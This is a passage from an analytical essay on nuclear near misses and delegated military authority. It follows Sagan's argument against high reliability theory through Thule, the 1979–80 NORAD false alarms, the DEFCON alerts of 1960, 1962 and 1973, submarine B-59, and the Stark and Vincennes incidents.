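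Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied to Sagan with some direct evidence. He thought new security measures could also damage guards' belief that they were valued members of a team, and interviews suggested that such harm had occurred at some American plants after 2001. But he pointed out, and says Sagan accepts, that this doesn't rule out a substantial benefit from extra guards. It shows that hiring them needs careful thought first. That seems the right reading of the 2004 argument and of the calculation above, in which three channels with a shared weakness still beat a single channel by a factor of 20.

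### The bomber over Thule

Sagan's best example of a dangerous backup comes from Thule, an American base in Greenland. In response to Soviet long-range missiles, the United States built radars to warn of an attack early and planned to launch its vulnerable bombers on that warning. Thule had one of these radars. If its link went dead, Strategic Air Command would not know whether the communications had failed or a Soviet bomb had destroyed the base.

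NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that warns of attack, dealt with this by installing "bomb alarm" sensors there, which would report a nuclear explosion by radio. SAC wanted to be certain and to have its own source of warning, so it kept a B-52 circling over the base to see whether an attack had begun. The B-52 belonged to the airborne alert force, so it carried hydrogen bombs. According to Sagan, nobody at SAC headquarters or the Pentagon imagined that the aircraft might crash and set off a nuclear explosion, which would have looked like confirmation of a Soviet attack.

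If one of the bombs had exploded close to the base, the radar would have gone silent, the bomb alarm would have signalled a nuclear blast and the B-52 would not have answered its radio. An officer in Nebraska would have had three sources in agreement, but the same accident would have caused all three results.

In January 1968 a fire broke out aboard a B-52 on this mission, and the aircraft crashed on the sea ice near the base. Conventional explosive in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion, because the designers had built the bombs so that an accidental blast of this kind should not start a nuclear reaction. This supports high reliability theory, since engineers had foreseen one step in a possible accident and guarded against it. Their success does not excuse the planners of the monitoring mission, who had not foreseen that such a sequence of events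 could happen.

Civilian leaders cancelled the airborne alert in 1968 after a series of B-52 crashes, but SAC went on planning to fly nuclear-armed B-52s over Thule in future crises. It could have sent an aircraft without bombs, which would have kept the extra observer and removed the danger. Sagan's political explanation fits the original decision to fly the bombers over Thule well, because SAC had wanted its own source of warning even though NORAD already had one. But an organisation could also have missed the danger without any rivalry, so the crash itself supports Perrow's account of complexity more clearly than Sagan's account of interests.

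### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

Two later failures happened inside the warning system. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how it worked. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine and radars then tracked the missile, so a real attack should have shown up in two physically different ways. When a detection looked threatening, duty officers at four command posts held a conference to assess it. A second kind of conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and a third would have brought in the president.

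False indications were routine. Hart and Goldwater, two US senators who investigated for the Senate Armed Services Committee, counted 147 first-stage conferences on possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980. Only four events in that period reached the second stage, and no event had ever reached the third.

One of the four came on 9 November 1979, when NORAD's computers showed a mass missile attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives the usual explanation, that a technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape simulating a large Soviet strike. In *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, Wright (2016) says the computer then inexplicably sent the data to the main warning centres. Official explanations varied, and the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, a collection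 of declassified documents, gives the apparent cause as routine testing of an overworked computer. In each of these accounts, simulated data entered a live system, which processed it as real.

Missile crews went on high alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the airborne command post, from which a president could direct a war, took off without the president. Satellites and radars showed no sign of an attack, as PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains, and this ended the alert. By the Union of Concerned Scientists' account, leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes. The tape had not affected the sensors, so they gave an independent check on the computer, and that check worked as high reliability theory predicts.

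After the accident, NORAD sensibly spent $16 million on a separate centre for testing software, so that nobody would have to test on the live system. But the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had already criticised the computers and their management in 1978. GAO later noted that nobody took effective action on its recommendations and that the Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the false attack.

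The next failure began at about 2:26 in the morning on 3 June 1980. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller ordered the bomber crews to start their engines anyway. The display cleared, then showed a launch of intercontinental missiles, and after that the Pentagon's command post received its own report of submarine-launched missiles.

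The cause was a faulty chip in equipment that prepared messages for the other command posts. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent these posts test messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. The line check was a safety measure, but its format allowed a small fault to produce a false warning of nuclear attack. NORAD's staff couldn't see the error because they had no display of the messages they were sending.

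Officers stopped this false alarm within minutes because they noticed that the sensors showed nothing, that the numbers followed no pattern a real attack would produce, and that different command posts had different numbers. Even so, the Pentagon's duty officer called a second-stage conference, mainly to make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off, as the procedures for such a conference required, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. This is a small example of tight coupling, because the response continued after the reason for it had gone.

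Three days later, NORAD was running its system in the same configuration as on 3 June to find the fault when the error recurred, and SAC's bomber crews started their engines again. The November accident had already shown the danger of testing on live equipment, but the separate test centre did not begin work until the end of September.

NORAD then stopped sending test messages in the form of attack warnings, added software to check outgoing messages, and gave its staff a display of what they were sending. SAC told its duty officer that in most conditions he should compare NORAD's report with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. Each change addressed a cause of the June alerts, but a 1985 GAO review found that false events had not stopped. NORAD's spokesmen thought it might send out false information two or three times a year, but it had kept no records of computer and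 communications errors before June 1980, which made it difficult to learn from near misses.

Investigators disagreed about how dangerous the false messages had been. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war, and that "the total system worked properly" because people had corrected the machines. According to Time, the defence secretary, Harold Brown, gave President Carter much the same assurance in a memo, saying that the automated parts might occasionally mislead but nobody would take an irreversible step on ambiguous computer data. GAO wrote in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis. In testimony four years later, it said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" because of a 46-cent chip and lax test procedures.

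They were partly judging different things. Launching missiles would have needed many more decisions by senior people, and nothing suggests that anyone was about to make them, whereas a duty controller could have bomber engines started because of a number on a screen. Hart and Goldwater considered that prudent, since crews have only minutes to escape and can shut the engines down again. It is riskier if the other side is watching and cannot tell a precaution from preparation for an attack. The senators also worried about "an air of confusion" after the officers decided that the data were wrong, because it was not clear that they could have recognised a real attack soon after the false one.

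The two cases support Sagan's argument about interests less than NORAD's fragmented management might suggest. Eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices had worked on the computers, and the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had made NORAD use standard machines that did not suit its work. But Hart and Goldwater found no evidence that divided command had contributed to the June alerts, and GAO attributed the false warnings to procedural errors and too few software checks. Conflicting interests may explain why NORAD had poor computers for so long, but not why a particular chip caused an alert.

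### What would count against the theory?

Todd La Porte and other high reliability scholars replied to *The Limits of Safety* in a 1994 exchange. La Porte, a leading figure in the group, objected in effect that Sagan had set up a straw man. La Porte and his colleagues had studied how a few organisations did hazardous work unusually well. They had not promised that an organisation that met a list of conditions would have no accidents, and they did not see their findings as a rival to Perrow's. This is a fair complaint about the word "theory", but it leaves open whether a military command can meet the conditions at all. In his debate with Waltz, Sagan argues that conflicting interests work against each condition. Units add backups for their own benefit, blame discourages reporting, and strong cultures lead people to hide mistakes.

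A more serious complaint is that Perrow's theory is hard to falsify. It predicts bad accidents "over time" without giving a rate, so its defenders can always say that a good record has not lasted long enough. Near misses don't settle the argument either, because both sides can cite them as evidence. Sagan could cite the false alarm caused by the training tape, while his critics could reply that satellite data contradicted it.

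None of these failures led to an accidental nuclear detonation or launch. Horowitz and colleagues go further and say that there is no known case of an accidental war. If the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation were 5% a year, the probability of going 50 years without one would be about 8%. At 1% a year, it would be about 60%. Fifty years without an accidental detonation is therefore good evidence against a 5% annual risk but almost none against a 1% risk, which would still be alarming.

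Sagan tried to test his argument against a hard case. He chose the United States because it had a highly professional military under strong civilian control, and any serious problems found there would probably be worse elsewhere. He also examined whether organisations changed dangerous procedures after a near miss, a point on which the theories differ. SAC's plans for Thule support his argument, but NORAD's repairs after June 1980 are at least partly evidence against it, since they were quick and addressed the causes.

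Sagan wrote at the end of the book that the military had done its job of avoiding catastrophe with less success than the public knew, but with more than anyone should reasonably have expected. The second half is a concession, because if organisations do better than a theory led people to expect, either they were lucky or the theory leaves out something they do well. Sagan leans towards luck, and compares the Cold War to a walk across thin ice. The record at Thule and NORAD suggests that luck played a part, but so did sound bomb design and independent sensors.

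Other critics think both schools address the wrong question. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the findings of high reliability research have limited use for complex, high-risk systems, and that safety needs an approach that covers the whole system. The 1979 warning shows why reliability is not enough. The computer may have processed the simulated attack exactly as it would have processed a real one. If so, a more reliable computer would still have given the false warning.

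The choice of theory affects what a government should do. Someone who believes in high reliability will want better training, better checks and more honest reporting. Sagan wants these too, but doubts that they are enough, so he also recommends changing the system itself. In the debate with Waltz, he urges the United States and Russia to become more like some of the newest nuclear states, with very small arsenals, weapon components stored away from the missiles and aircraft, and civilians in control of the warheads. A false alarm could not then lead to an immediate launch, but the weapons might also not be ready in a real attack, so officers responsible for prompt retaliation have good reason to resist.

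## What did delegated authority lead to in the nuclear alerts of 1960, 1962 and 1973?

In a crisis, leaders have usually done the opposite of what Sagan recommends and brought their nuclear forces closer to firing. American leaders do this by ordering a defence readiness condition, or DEFCON, on a scale from 5 (the lowest readiness) to 1 (nuclear war). The Joint Chiefs introduced the scale on 1 November 1959. Until then, according to an official NORAD history, readiness conditions had varied between commands, which could have caused great confusion in an emergency.

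Every command used the same DEFCON levels, but each had its own list of actions for each level. An order for DEFCON 3 could lead to many prepared steps, such as loading weapons, moving aircraft to other airfields and calling crews back to base. The secretary of defence who gave the order had probably not read most of the lists. As with a rule of engagement, someone had chosen each step in advance, without knowing what the crisis would be about.

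In *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management*, Sagan (1985) examined the nuclear alerts of May 1960, October 1962 and October 1973. Sagan and Suri later used declassified documents in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* to show that President Nixon had ordered another in October 1969 to signal that he would do whatever was necessary to end the Vietnam War.

### The "quiet" alert of May 1960

The Soviet Union shot down a U-2, an American high-altitude spy plane, on 1 May 1960. Two weeks later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, came to a summit in Paris with terms that the Americans thought were meant to wreck it. Around midnight on 15 May the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, who was in Paris with President Eisenhower, asked Washington for "a quiet increase in command readiness", mainly in communications, and without public notice if possible. The Joint Chiefs turned this into an order to the commands,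 and American forces went from DEFCON 4 to DEFCON 3, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*. The National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021) says this was the first use of the new scale.

Gates explained his order to senators two weeks later (Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, *Hearing Regarding Summit Conference of May, 1960 and Incidents Relating Thereto*, 1960). He had no information that Soviet forces were massing, did not expect a surprise attack and did not mean to move any forces. He had told the president and the secretary of state beforehand but had not consulted the National Security Council. Some commands went further than he had anticipated. In one or two places, officers thought the order required a couple more aircraft on alert and called in pilots who were at home or off duty.

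Nobody had disobeyed Gates. The Joint Chiefs interpreted his request, the commands interpreted the Joint Chiefs' order, and pilots ended up leaving their homes because of an instruction about communications. By Gates's account, the effect was small, about two extra aircraft. But he had not known that his message would have this effect, and he would have been just as unaware if the effect had been larger.

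The hearing also shows how hard it is for outsiders to interpret an alert. Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, who approved of the order, called it a worldwide "air alert" and a show of strength. Gates corrected him, saying it was a command readiness and communications alert, but agreed that it had been a good thing to do. Hickenlooper could question the man who gave the order, while a Soviet analyst would have had much less information to explain the sudden increase in American radio traffic. Gates also seems to have been undecided about whether he wanted the Soviet Union to notice. He had asked for quiet, yet he told the senators that the alert made it possible to raise readiness further "promptly and convincingly".

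Afterwards the Joint Chiefs recommended holding unannounced alerts more often. More practice would help commands carry out an order quickly, and perhaps more uniformly, but the next defence secretary would not learn from it what was on the commands' lists.

### The alert of October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Soviet-backed Egypt had the upper hand in the first days, but by late October Israel was winning. On the night of 24 October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent President Nixon a letter proposing that the two powers send troops together and hinting that otherwise he might act alone. A small group of officials met at the White House without Nixon, and Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, and James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, ordered DEFCON 3. They wanted Soviet intelligence to notice the alert, but Burr (2009) recounts that they could not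 keep it secret from everyone else, and Americans heard about it on the morning news.

The order affected forces that had little to do with the Middle East. According to the National Security Archive, 99.5% of American intercontinental missiles were on high alert during the war. Paratroopers prepared to deploy. B-52 bombers on Guam flew back to bases in the United States to prepare for launch, according to The National Interest's *In 1973, America and Russia Almost Fought a Nuclear War over Syria*, while Air & Space Magazine reports that crews loaded B-52s on Guam with nuclear weapons. Both accounts may be true if they describe different aircraft or different times. Either move would have looked serious to a Soviet officer who did not know that Washington meant the alert as a warning against sending troops to Egypt.

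Mechanics repairing one of the klaxons at Kincheloe Air Force Base in Michigan then accidentally set off the whole alarm system, according to *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War*, a list compiled by the Canadian physician Alan Phillips. B-52 crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The duty officer realised that the alarm was false and recalled them before any took off.

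James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Bunk quotes, calls the alert as a whole "probably the most dangerous moment" of the second half of the Cold War. Smithsonian Magazine takes a similar but milder view. It says officials ordered the alert to prevent fighting but could have lost control of events at some moments. The best evidence that the alert was less dangerous comes from Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the Politburo's discussions. He later wrote that the alert puzzled the Soviet leaders, who considered raising the readiness of their own forces but decided not to respond.

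Soviet nuclear forces did not respond with a comparable alert in any of the three cases. An American step that no leader had chosen could therefore frighten Moscow, but it did not set off prepared Soviet steps that would have frightened Washington in turn. Sagan worried that leaders might conclude from this record that alerts are a safe way to send a signal. Nobody has seen how a crisis ends when both forces are at high readiness and each side's precautions give the other more reason to take precautions.

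### What Washington ordered in October 1962, and what commanders added

The October 1962 crisis lasted longer and involved far more forces. President Kennedy announced on 22 October that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba and that the US Navy would stop further deliveries. American forces went to DEFCON 3 that day. Two days later, SAC went to DEFCON 2 and stayed there for about four weeks.

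General Thomas Power, the commander of Strategic Air Command, also sent his crews an unscrambled message over open radio, as JFK+50's *Missile Crisis Day 9* (2015) recounts. Kennedy had approved the higher readiness but had not asked for a broadcast that Soviet listeners could hear. Power asked his officers for calm judgement and told them to telephone if an instruction was unclear, so the message was milder than the personal nuclear threat some writers take it to be. He was entitled to address his own command, which made the broadcast what Bouchard calls an "unanticipated authorized action".

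America's European allies did not want an alert that might provoke the Soviet Union. General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, was allowed to decide for himself and did not order one. According to Alan Phillips, several of Norstad's subordinates raised the readiness of bases in West Germany, Italy, Turkey and Britain anyway, largely because the commander of the US Air Force in Europe had begun his own preparations on 17 October. Kennedy was still trying to keep the discovery of the missiles secret then, five days before his speech.

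Bouchard describes a tension between using forces to support diplomacy and preparing them for war. The air force commander in Europe was doing the second job well, since he expected trouble and wanted his aircraft ready. But a Soviet officer watching his bases could not have known that NATO's supreme commander had decided against an alert.

### Nuclear missiles on interceptors

Two of the October 1962 incidents involved interceptors, fighters meant to shoot down Soviet bombers. At DEFCON 3, standing procedures allowed ground crews to arm them with nuclear missiles, which could destroy a bomber even with a near miss. The order to arm them came with the alert level, without a separate decision by Kennedy.

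On 27 October Captain Charles Maultsby took off in a U-2 from Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska to fly to the North Pole and back, collecting debris from Soviet nuclear tests. The flight was part of a SAC programme that nobody had stopped for the crisis. Maultsby navigated by the stars, but the northern lights hid them. He turned the wrong way and flew over Chukotka, the Soviet territory across the Bering Strait from Alaska. Soviet MiG fighters took off to intercept him.

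The Air Force sent F-102 interceptors from Alaska to protect Maultsby. They carried nuclear air-to-air missiles because of DEFCON 3. Sagan found that nothing physical would have stopped an F-102 pilot from firing one without permission, so the safeguard was the pilot's discipline. But the MiGs and the F-102s never met. Maultsby, almost out of fuel, glided back to Alaska and landed.

For a nuclear missile to explode, a MiG would have had to follow the U-2 far enough to meet the F-102s, and an American pilot would then have had to decide to fire. The more serious danger was probably that Moscow would misread the flight as a sign of attack. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that the Soviet Union could easily have mistaken the intruder for a nuclear bomber. He had reason to worry, because even a plane recognized as a spy plane might have been taking last photographs before an attack. By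 the time the American government learned that the pilot had gone astray, it could not have warned Moscow in time even if it had wanted to.

The National Security Archive (2008) noted that the Air Force still classified this intrusion as top secret decades later, although the journalist Michael Dobbs had found a map of Maultsby's exact route in the US National Archives. Vanity Fair published Dobbs's reconstruction, which draws on Maultsby's unpublished journals and interviews with U-2 pilots and SAC staff.

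The other interceptor incident began around midnight on 25 October at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota. A guard saw a figure climbing the fence, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field, a Wisconsin airfield where nuclear-armed F-106 interceptors were on alert, faulty wiring set off the klaxon for pilots to take off. Racket's *The Duluth, Minnesota, Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War* quotes Sagan's explanation that the klaxon signalled a Soviet attack, and that the pilots started their engines fully believing one had begun.

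The pilots also thought an attack much more likely when the klaxon rang because commanders had told them there would be no practice scrambles during DEFCON 3. This was a sensible safety rule, because it kept pilots from practising with nuclear weapons in a crisis, but it also removed the most common innocent explanation for the klaxon. An officer at Volk Field telephoned Duluth and learned of the mistake. By the usual account, another officer then drove on to the runway, flashing his lights, to stop the aircraft.

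The historian Beach (2014), who tested the popular version, points out that the take-off alarm sounded at Volk Field, not at Duluth, where many retellings place the aircraft. He also doubts that the figure on the fence was a bear, although almost everyone now says it was; the animal makes no difference to the risk. If the F-106s had taken off, their pilots would have been looking for Soviet bombers in a sky where SAC was keeping many B-52s. They would still have needed to find an aircraft, misidentify it and fire, and controllers on the ground could have called them back by radio. The incident was therefore several steps from a nuclear explosion, although a wiring fault and a frightened guard had been enough to set off the alarm.

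### Missiles at Vandenberg and Malmstrom

Crews at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California normally fired intercontinental missiles over the Pacific as tests. When DEFCON 3 was declared, they put nuclear warheads on the test missiles so that SAC could use them in war. According to a passage from *The Limits of Safety* quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), one Atlas was already prepared for a scheduled test. The crew fired it without a warhead on 26 October. Alan Phillips calls the missile a Titan, but Sagan's account is the better authority.

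The standing rule in this case was the test timetable, which the people at Vandenberg had authority to follow. No one in Washington seems to have thought of cancelling the launch, and it went ahead. If Soviet intelligence knew that the base had armed its missiles and then saw one rise, it had little time to work out that this one was harmless. There is no sign that the Soviet Union noticed the launch or reacted to it, so the apparent lack of a response is weak evidence of how it would have reacted if it had noticed.

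At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the problem came from an order to hurry. The new Minuteman missile could lift off within a minute of a launch command, and officers in two separate control centres had to agree to a launch, to guard against misuse. In October 1962 only part of the system was ready, but Power ordered the local commander, Colonel Burton Andrus, to find a way to launch the first group anyway. According to Malmstrom Air Force Base's *Missile crisis spurs untested ICBM usage*, Boeing's technicians had not finished their tests, nobody was entirely sure the missiles would work and Andrus's men had to "kluge the system".

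Connor's *Military 'bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis* reports Sagan's finding that officers "jerry-rigged" the missiles so that they could launch them immediately and independently. This improvised arrangement bypassed the need for a second control centre. Alan Phillips adds that the equipment and codes needed for a launch, normally stored separately, were put in the silo because there were no armed guards to escort them.

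The headline on Connor's article goes further than this evidence. The officers gained the physical ability to launch without Washington, but not permission, and nobody has shown that any of them considered doing it. The order to get the missiles ready came from the head of SAC, so this was hardly a plot against the president. The arrangement was dangerous because Power gave Andrus a goal and left him to decide which safeguards were obstacles to it. This is the always/never dilemma on a single base. In a week when war seemed likely, Andrus's superiors wanted to be sure that the missiles would fire, and he provided that assurance by weakening the protection against an unauthorised launch.

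Official accounts disagree about when the first missile was ready. Malmstrom's history puts it at 3:07 p.m. on 27 October. Air Force Global Strike Command says installation began early on 21 October and the missile went on alert five days later, on the 26th. Historians have had to work through such questions slowly. Burr, in *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis*, writes that the Air Force took more than 13 years to answer a request for SAC's own history of the crisis and another five to resolve the appeal.

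The slow release of records also makes it hard to judge stories that rest on memory. In 2015 John Bordne, a former airman, said that missile crews on Okinawa had received launch orders on 28 October 1962 and that their captain had refused to carry them out. In *Near Nuclear Launch*, Mindling (2025), who served on a crew for the same type of missile, objects that a claim this large needs more than one or two witnesses. No document has confirmed Bordne's account, so it should not be counted as evidence alongside Volk Field and Malmstrom.

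### The radar warning of 28 October

NORAD's missile-warning radars pointed north, towards the Soviet Union. During the Cuban missile crisis, NORAD hurriedly turned a few other radars towards Cuba, including one at Moorestown, New Jersey. Just before nine in the morning on 28 October 1962, the operators there reported that a missile from Cuba would hit the Tampa area of Florida at 9:02.

Operators at the Moorestown radar had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon in the same direction. Aspects of History's *Nuclear Near Misses* credits human common sense with stopping such alarms, but at Moorestown it seems to have come late. By Alan Phillips's account, other radars that should have confirmed or contradicted the report were not operating, and the office that normally warned Moorestown about passing satellites was doing other work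 because of the crisis. NORAD learned that the report was false when 9:02, the predicted time of impact, passed and nobody detected an explosion.

The operators had authority to report an attack but not to retaliate, which helped keep the false alarm from escalating. The small size of the supposed attack also helped. A single missile aimed near Tampa would not have destroyed America's bombers or killed its leaders, so officers could wait and see. A report of two hundred missiles would have given them much less reason to wait. The crisis had made a warning easier to believe. It had also made the warning system less reliable, because NORAD was using radars in a new role and had removed one of their usual checks.

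### Submarine B-59

The most famous Soviet near miss happened on 27 October in the western Atlantic, when American destroyers trapped the submarine B-59. The Navy signalled submarines to surface by dropping practice depth charges, which are about as powerful as hand grenades. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had described the method to Kennedy on 24 October, and the United States had sent a description to Moscow. Soviet submariners later said nobody had passed it on to them. The Americans did not know that B-59 carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead.

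The destroyers' crews followed a rule that their leaders knew about and considered mild. Inside the submarine, which was very hot, had foul air and was out of contact with Moscow, men heard explosions against the hull. If they had fired, a deliberate American signal mistaken for an attack would have caused inadvertent escalation.

Accounts differ on how close the crew came to firing the nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, who led a radio interception team on board, recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper, said that war might already have started and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. Two other officers, Vasili Arkhipov and the political officer, then calmed him down, and the submarine surfaced. Orlov described an argument rather than a formal vote, whereas Arms Control Wonk says that three officers voted on whether to use the torpedo and Arkhipov vetoed it. The commander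 of another submarine in the group doubted that Savitsky had ordered the torpedo prepared at all.

In his own account, from 1997, Arkhipov instead placed the danger after B-59 had surfaced. He said that American aircraft flew low over the submarine with searchlights and fired bursts past the conning tower, and that a captain could easily have believed he was under attack, dived and used his weapon. The officers realised in time that the Americans were not shooting at them.

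It is also uncertain who had authority to fire. The submarines' written orders seem to have allowed the nuclear torpedo to be used only on instructions from Moscow. But some officers remembered a senior admiral telling them before they sailed that they could use it if the Americans holed their hull. If the orders differed in this way, Savitsky would have had to decide which one applied when he was least able to ask for clarification. Arkhipov was chief of staff of the submarine brigade, so he had unusual influence with a captain.

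The evidence supports a frightening hour in which some of the crew may have thought about using the weapon, but not the common claim that one man's vote saved the world. Whichever witness is right, the American procedure was weak because the other side would see the signal as mild only if they knew what it meant.

### The U-2 over Cuba and the reprisal that Kennedy suspended

On the same day, a Soviet air-defence battery in Cuba shot down another U-2 and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. General Issa Pliyev, who commanded the Soviet forces on the island, had told Moscow that he would use his air defences if the Americans attacked, and Moscow had agreed. Moscow had kept much tighter control of nuclear weapons, at least on paper, ordering him not to use them without its permission.

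Anderson was only taking photographs, but the Soviet officers expected an invasion at any hour and had watched his aircraft cross the island. They also had to hide the nuclear-armed cruise missiles that, as Vanity Fair reports, their forces had brought early that morning to within 15 miles of the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay, ready to fire. When two of Pliyev's generals could not reach him, they gave the order themselves to shoot down the aircraft. The Soviet defence minister later mildly rebuked Pliyev, telling him that his men had been too hasty, although their act could have started a war.

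The generals fired deliberately, but the Soviet government had not intended the shot, so this was accidental escalation through incomplete control. Kennedy and his advisers could not know that, and because they had received a tougher message from Khrushchev that morning, they wondered whether he had decided to escalate.

On 23 October Kennedy had agreed that if the Soviets shot down a U-2, American aircraft would attack the battery responsible. The State Department's *October 27, 1962*, a list of documents from that day, shows that the Joint Chiefs discussed retaliation after the shootdown. They wanted to attack, but Kennedy decided to wait. He did not know who had ordered the shot. An air strike would have killed Soviet soldiers, and the Soviet Union might have retaliated in Berlin or Turkey. He was also about to send Khrushchev terms for ending the crisis and wanted to give him time to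 accept. If the Soviets fired on another aircraft, he could still attack the batteries in Cuba, perhaps all of them.

*Nuclear Weapons and 50 Years of International Political History* (Leitenberg, 1995) quotes the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. on the gap between violent talk and cautious action in the Cold War. Kennedy's decision is a good example, but caution would not have been enough if the reprisal had worked like the klaxon at Volk Field. The plan specified a trigger and a target in advance, much as a rule of engagement does, but the aircraft still needed an order to go, so Kennedy only had to withhold it. If he had authorized the local air commander to strike back at once, he would have had to learn of the shooting, change his mind and get a message through before the bombs fell.

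He could also reserve the decision for himself because the battery would still be there the next day. A captain with a missile coming towards his ship has no time to wait for a leader's decision. Rules for reprisal and rules for self-defence may look alike on paper, but a reprisal can almost always wait while a leader asks whether the first shot was intended.

Suspending a rule that the opponent knows about may lead him to doubt the next threat. Kennedy largely avoided this problem because the plan of 23 October was secret. The greater risk was to American pilots, who had to keep flying over Cuba without the protection that a reprisal might have given them. Kennedy's restraint also depended on the Soviet gunners. A second shot would have made it much harder for him to wait, and he could not control the officers who would decide whether to fire it.

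## What happened when ships and air defences fired on delegated authority?

Ships' crews and air-defence crews can seldom wait as Kennedy did. Modern warships record their radar data, so investigators can often reconstruct a crew's actions second by second. That makes the conventional cases better evidence about force used on delegated authority than most of the nuclear alerts. The sample is biased, however, because investigators don't examine cases in which a crew correctly ignored an airliner.

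### Tonkin Gulf: a real attack and an imaginary one

On 2 August 1964 the destroyer *Maddox* was collecting intelligence off North Vietnam, in waters where South Vietnamese boats had just raided two islands under a covert American programme. Bouchard writes that the Americans coordinated such patrols with the raids so that the patrols would not interfere, but the North Vietnamese had little reason to see the two as separate.

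At 3:00 p.m. *Maddox*'s radar picked up three torpedo boats approaching at high speed. The ship turned away from the coast and called for aircraft. At 4:05 it fired three shots, as a warning and to find the range. Three minutes later it opened fire in earnest at 9,000 yards, on the grounds that the boats had shown hostile intent. The boats launched four torpedoes, which all missed. According to Bouchard, American gunfire and aircraft sank one boat, damaged the other two and killed one of their commanders, while one machine-gun bullet hit *Maddox*.

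The crew had intelligence that an attack was likely and an hour to watch the boats, and they read the situation correctly. President Johnson's advisers thought a local commander might have attacked without permission, so he ruled out reprisals and sent Khrushchev a message over the hot line saying he hoped the attack would not be repeated. But when *Maddox* went back with a second destroyer, *Turner Joy*, both ships had orders to treat North Vietnamese forces "as belligerents from first detection" and to destroy any vessel that attacked them.

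On the night of 4 August the two ships reported another attack and fired for hours at radar contacts. The patrol's commander, Captain John Herrick, soon cabled that freak weather effects on radar and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the reports. Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam anyway, and on 7 August Congress passed the resolution that he later used to widen the war. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, concluded decades later that no attack happened that night.

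The United States answered the real attack with a diplomatic protest and the imaginary one with bombing. The crews' mistake only partly explains this difference. Bouchard notes that American officials had drawn up target lists and a draft resolution by June, so they already had a plan for responding when the false report arrived.

### *Stark*: the ship that did not fire

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 of its crew. Bouchard dates the attack to 10 May, which must be a mistake, since the U.S. Naval Institute and other accounts give the 17th.

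Iraq was at war with Iran, not with the United States, and its aircraft often flew down the Gulf to attack tankers. *Stark*'s crew tracked this one and had several minutes to act, but they didn't warn it by radio until late and never fired. The ship carried a Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can shoot at incoming missiles without an operator's command when it is in automatic mode, but the crew had not put it in that mode.

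The Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, concluded that the existing rules had been sufficient, because under them *Stark* could have warned the pilot in good time and, if he kept coming, defended itself before being hit. The crew held their fire because they thought an attack very unlikely, as it would have been on almost any other day. Iraq apologised and said its pilot had made a mistake. The United States accepted this and did not retaliate.

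The Navy removed *Stark*'s captain, and commanders in the Gulf received revised rules under which they did not have to wait to be shot at and had an unambiguous responsibility to protect their ships and crews. Given what Sharp had found, this changed less legally than it seems to. But any captain could see that failing to defend a ship, rather than firing in error, had just ended a colleague's career.

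### *Vincennes*: correct data, misread

Fourteen months later, on 3 July 1988, the cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with fighters. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the crew detected the aircraft seven minutes and five seconds before Captain Will Rogers decided to fire. Rogers learned of a possible threat about three minutes after the aircraft was detected, and had less than a minute to decide once it came within ten miles. The cruiser fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board the airliner.

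Rogers had reasons to expect an attack. He had intelligence warnings of something unusual over the Fourth of July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas. An Iranian military patrol plane was in a good position to guide an attacker. The airliner was 27 minutes behind schedule, flew three or four miles off the centre of its air corridor and did not answer repeated radio challenges.

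*Vincennes* had Aegis, a radar and computer system that tracks many targets at once. Investigators took the ship's data tapes apart and found that the system had worked and its readings had been accurate. The crew went wrong in several steps:

- An operator used the ship's IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment, which asks an aircraft's transponder for a code. He left its range setting over the airfield, and the setting did not follow the aircraft by itself. The ship received a military code once, possibly from a plane on the ground, and he announced an F-14.
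- A petty officer then reported several times, at the end by shouting, that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. His own screen would have shown it climbing.
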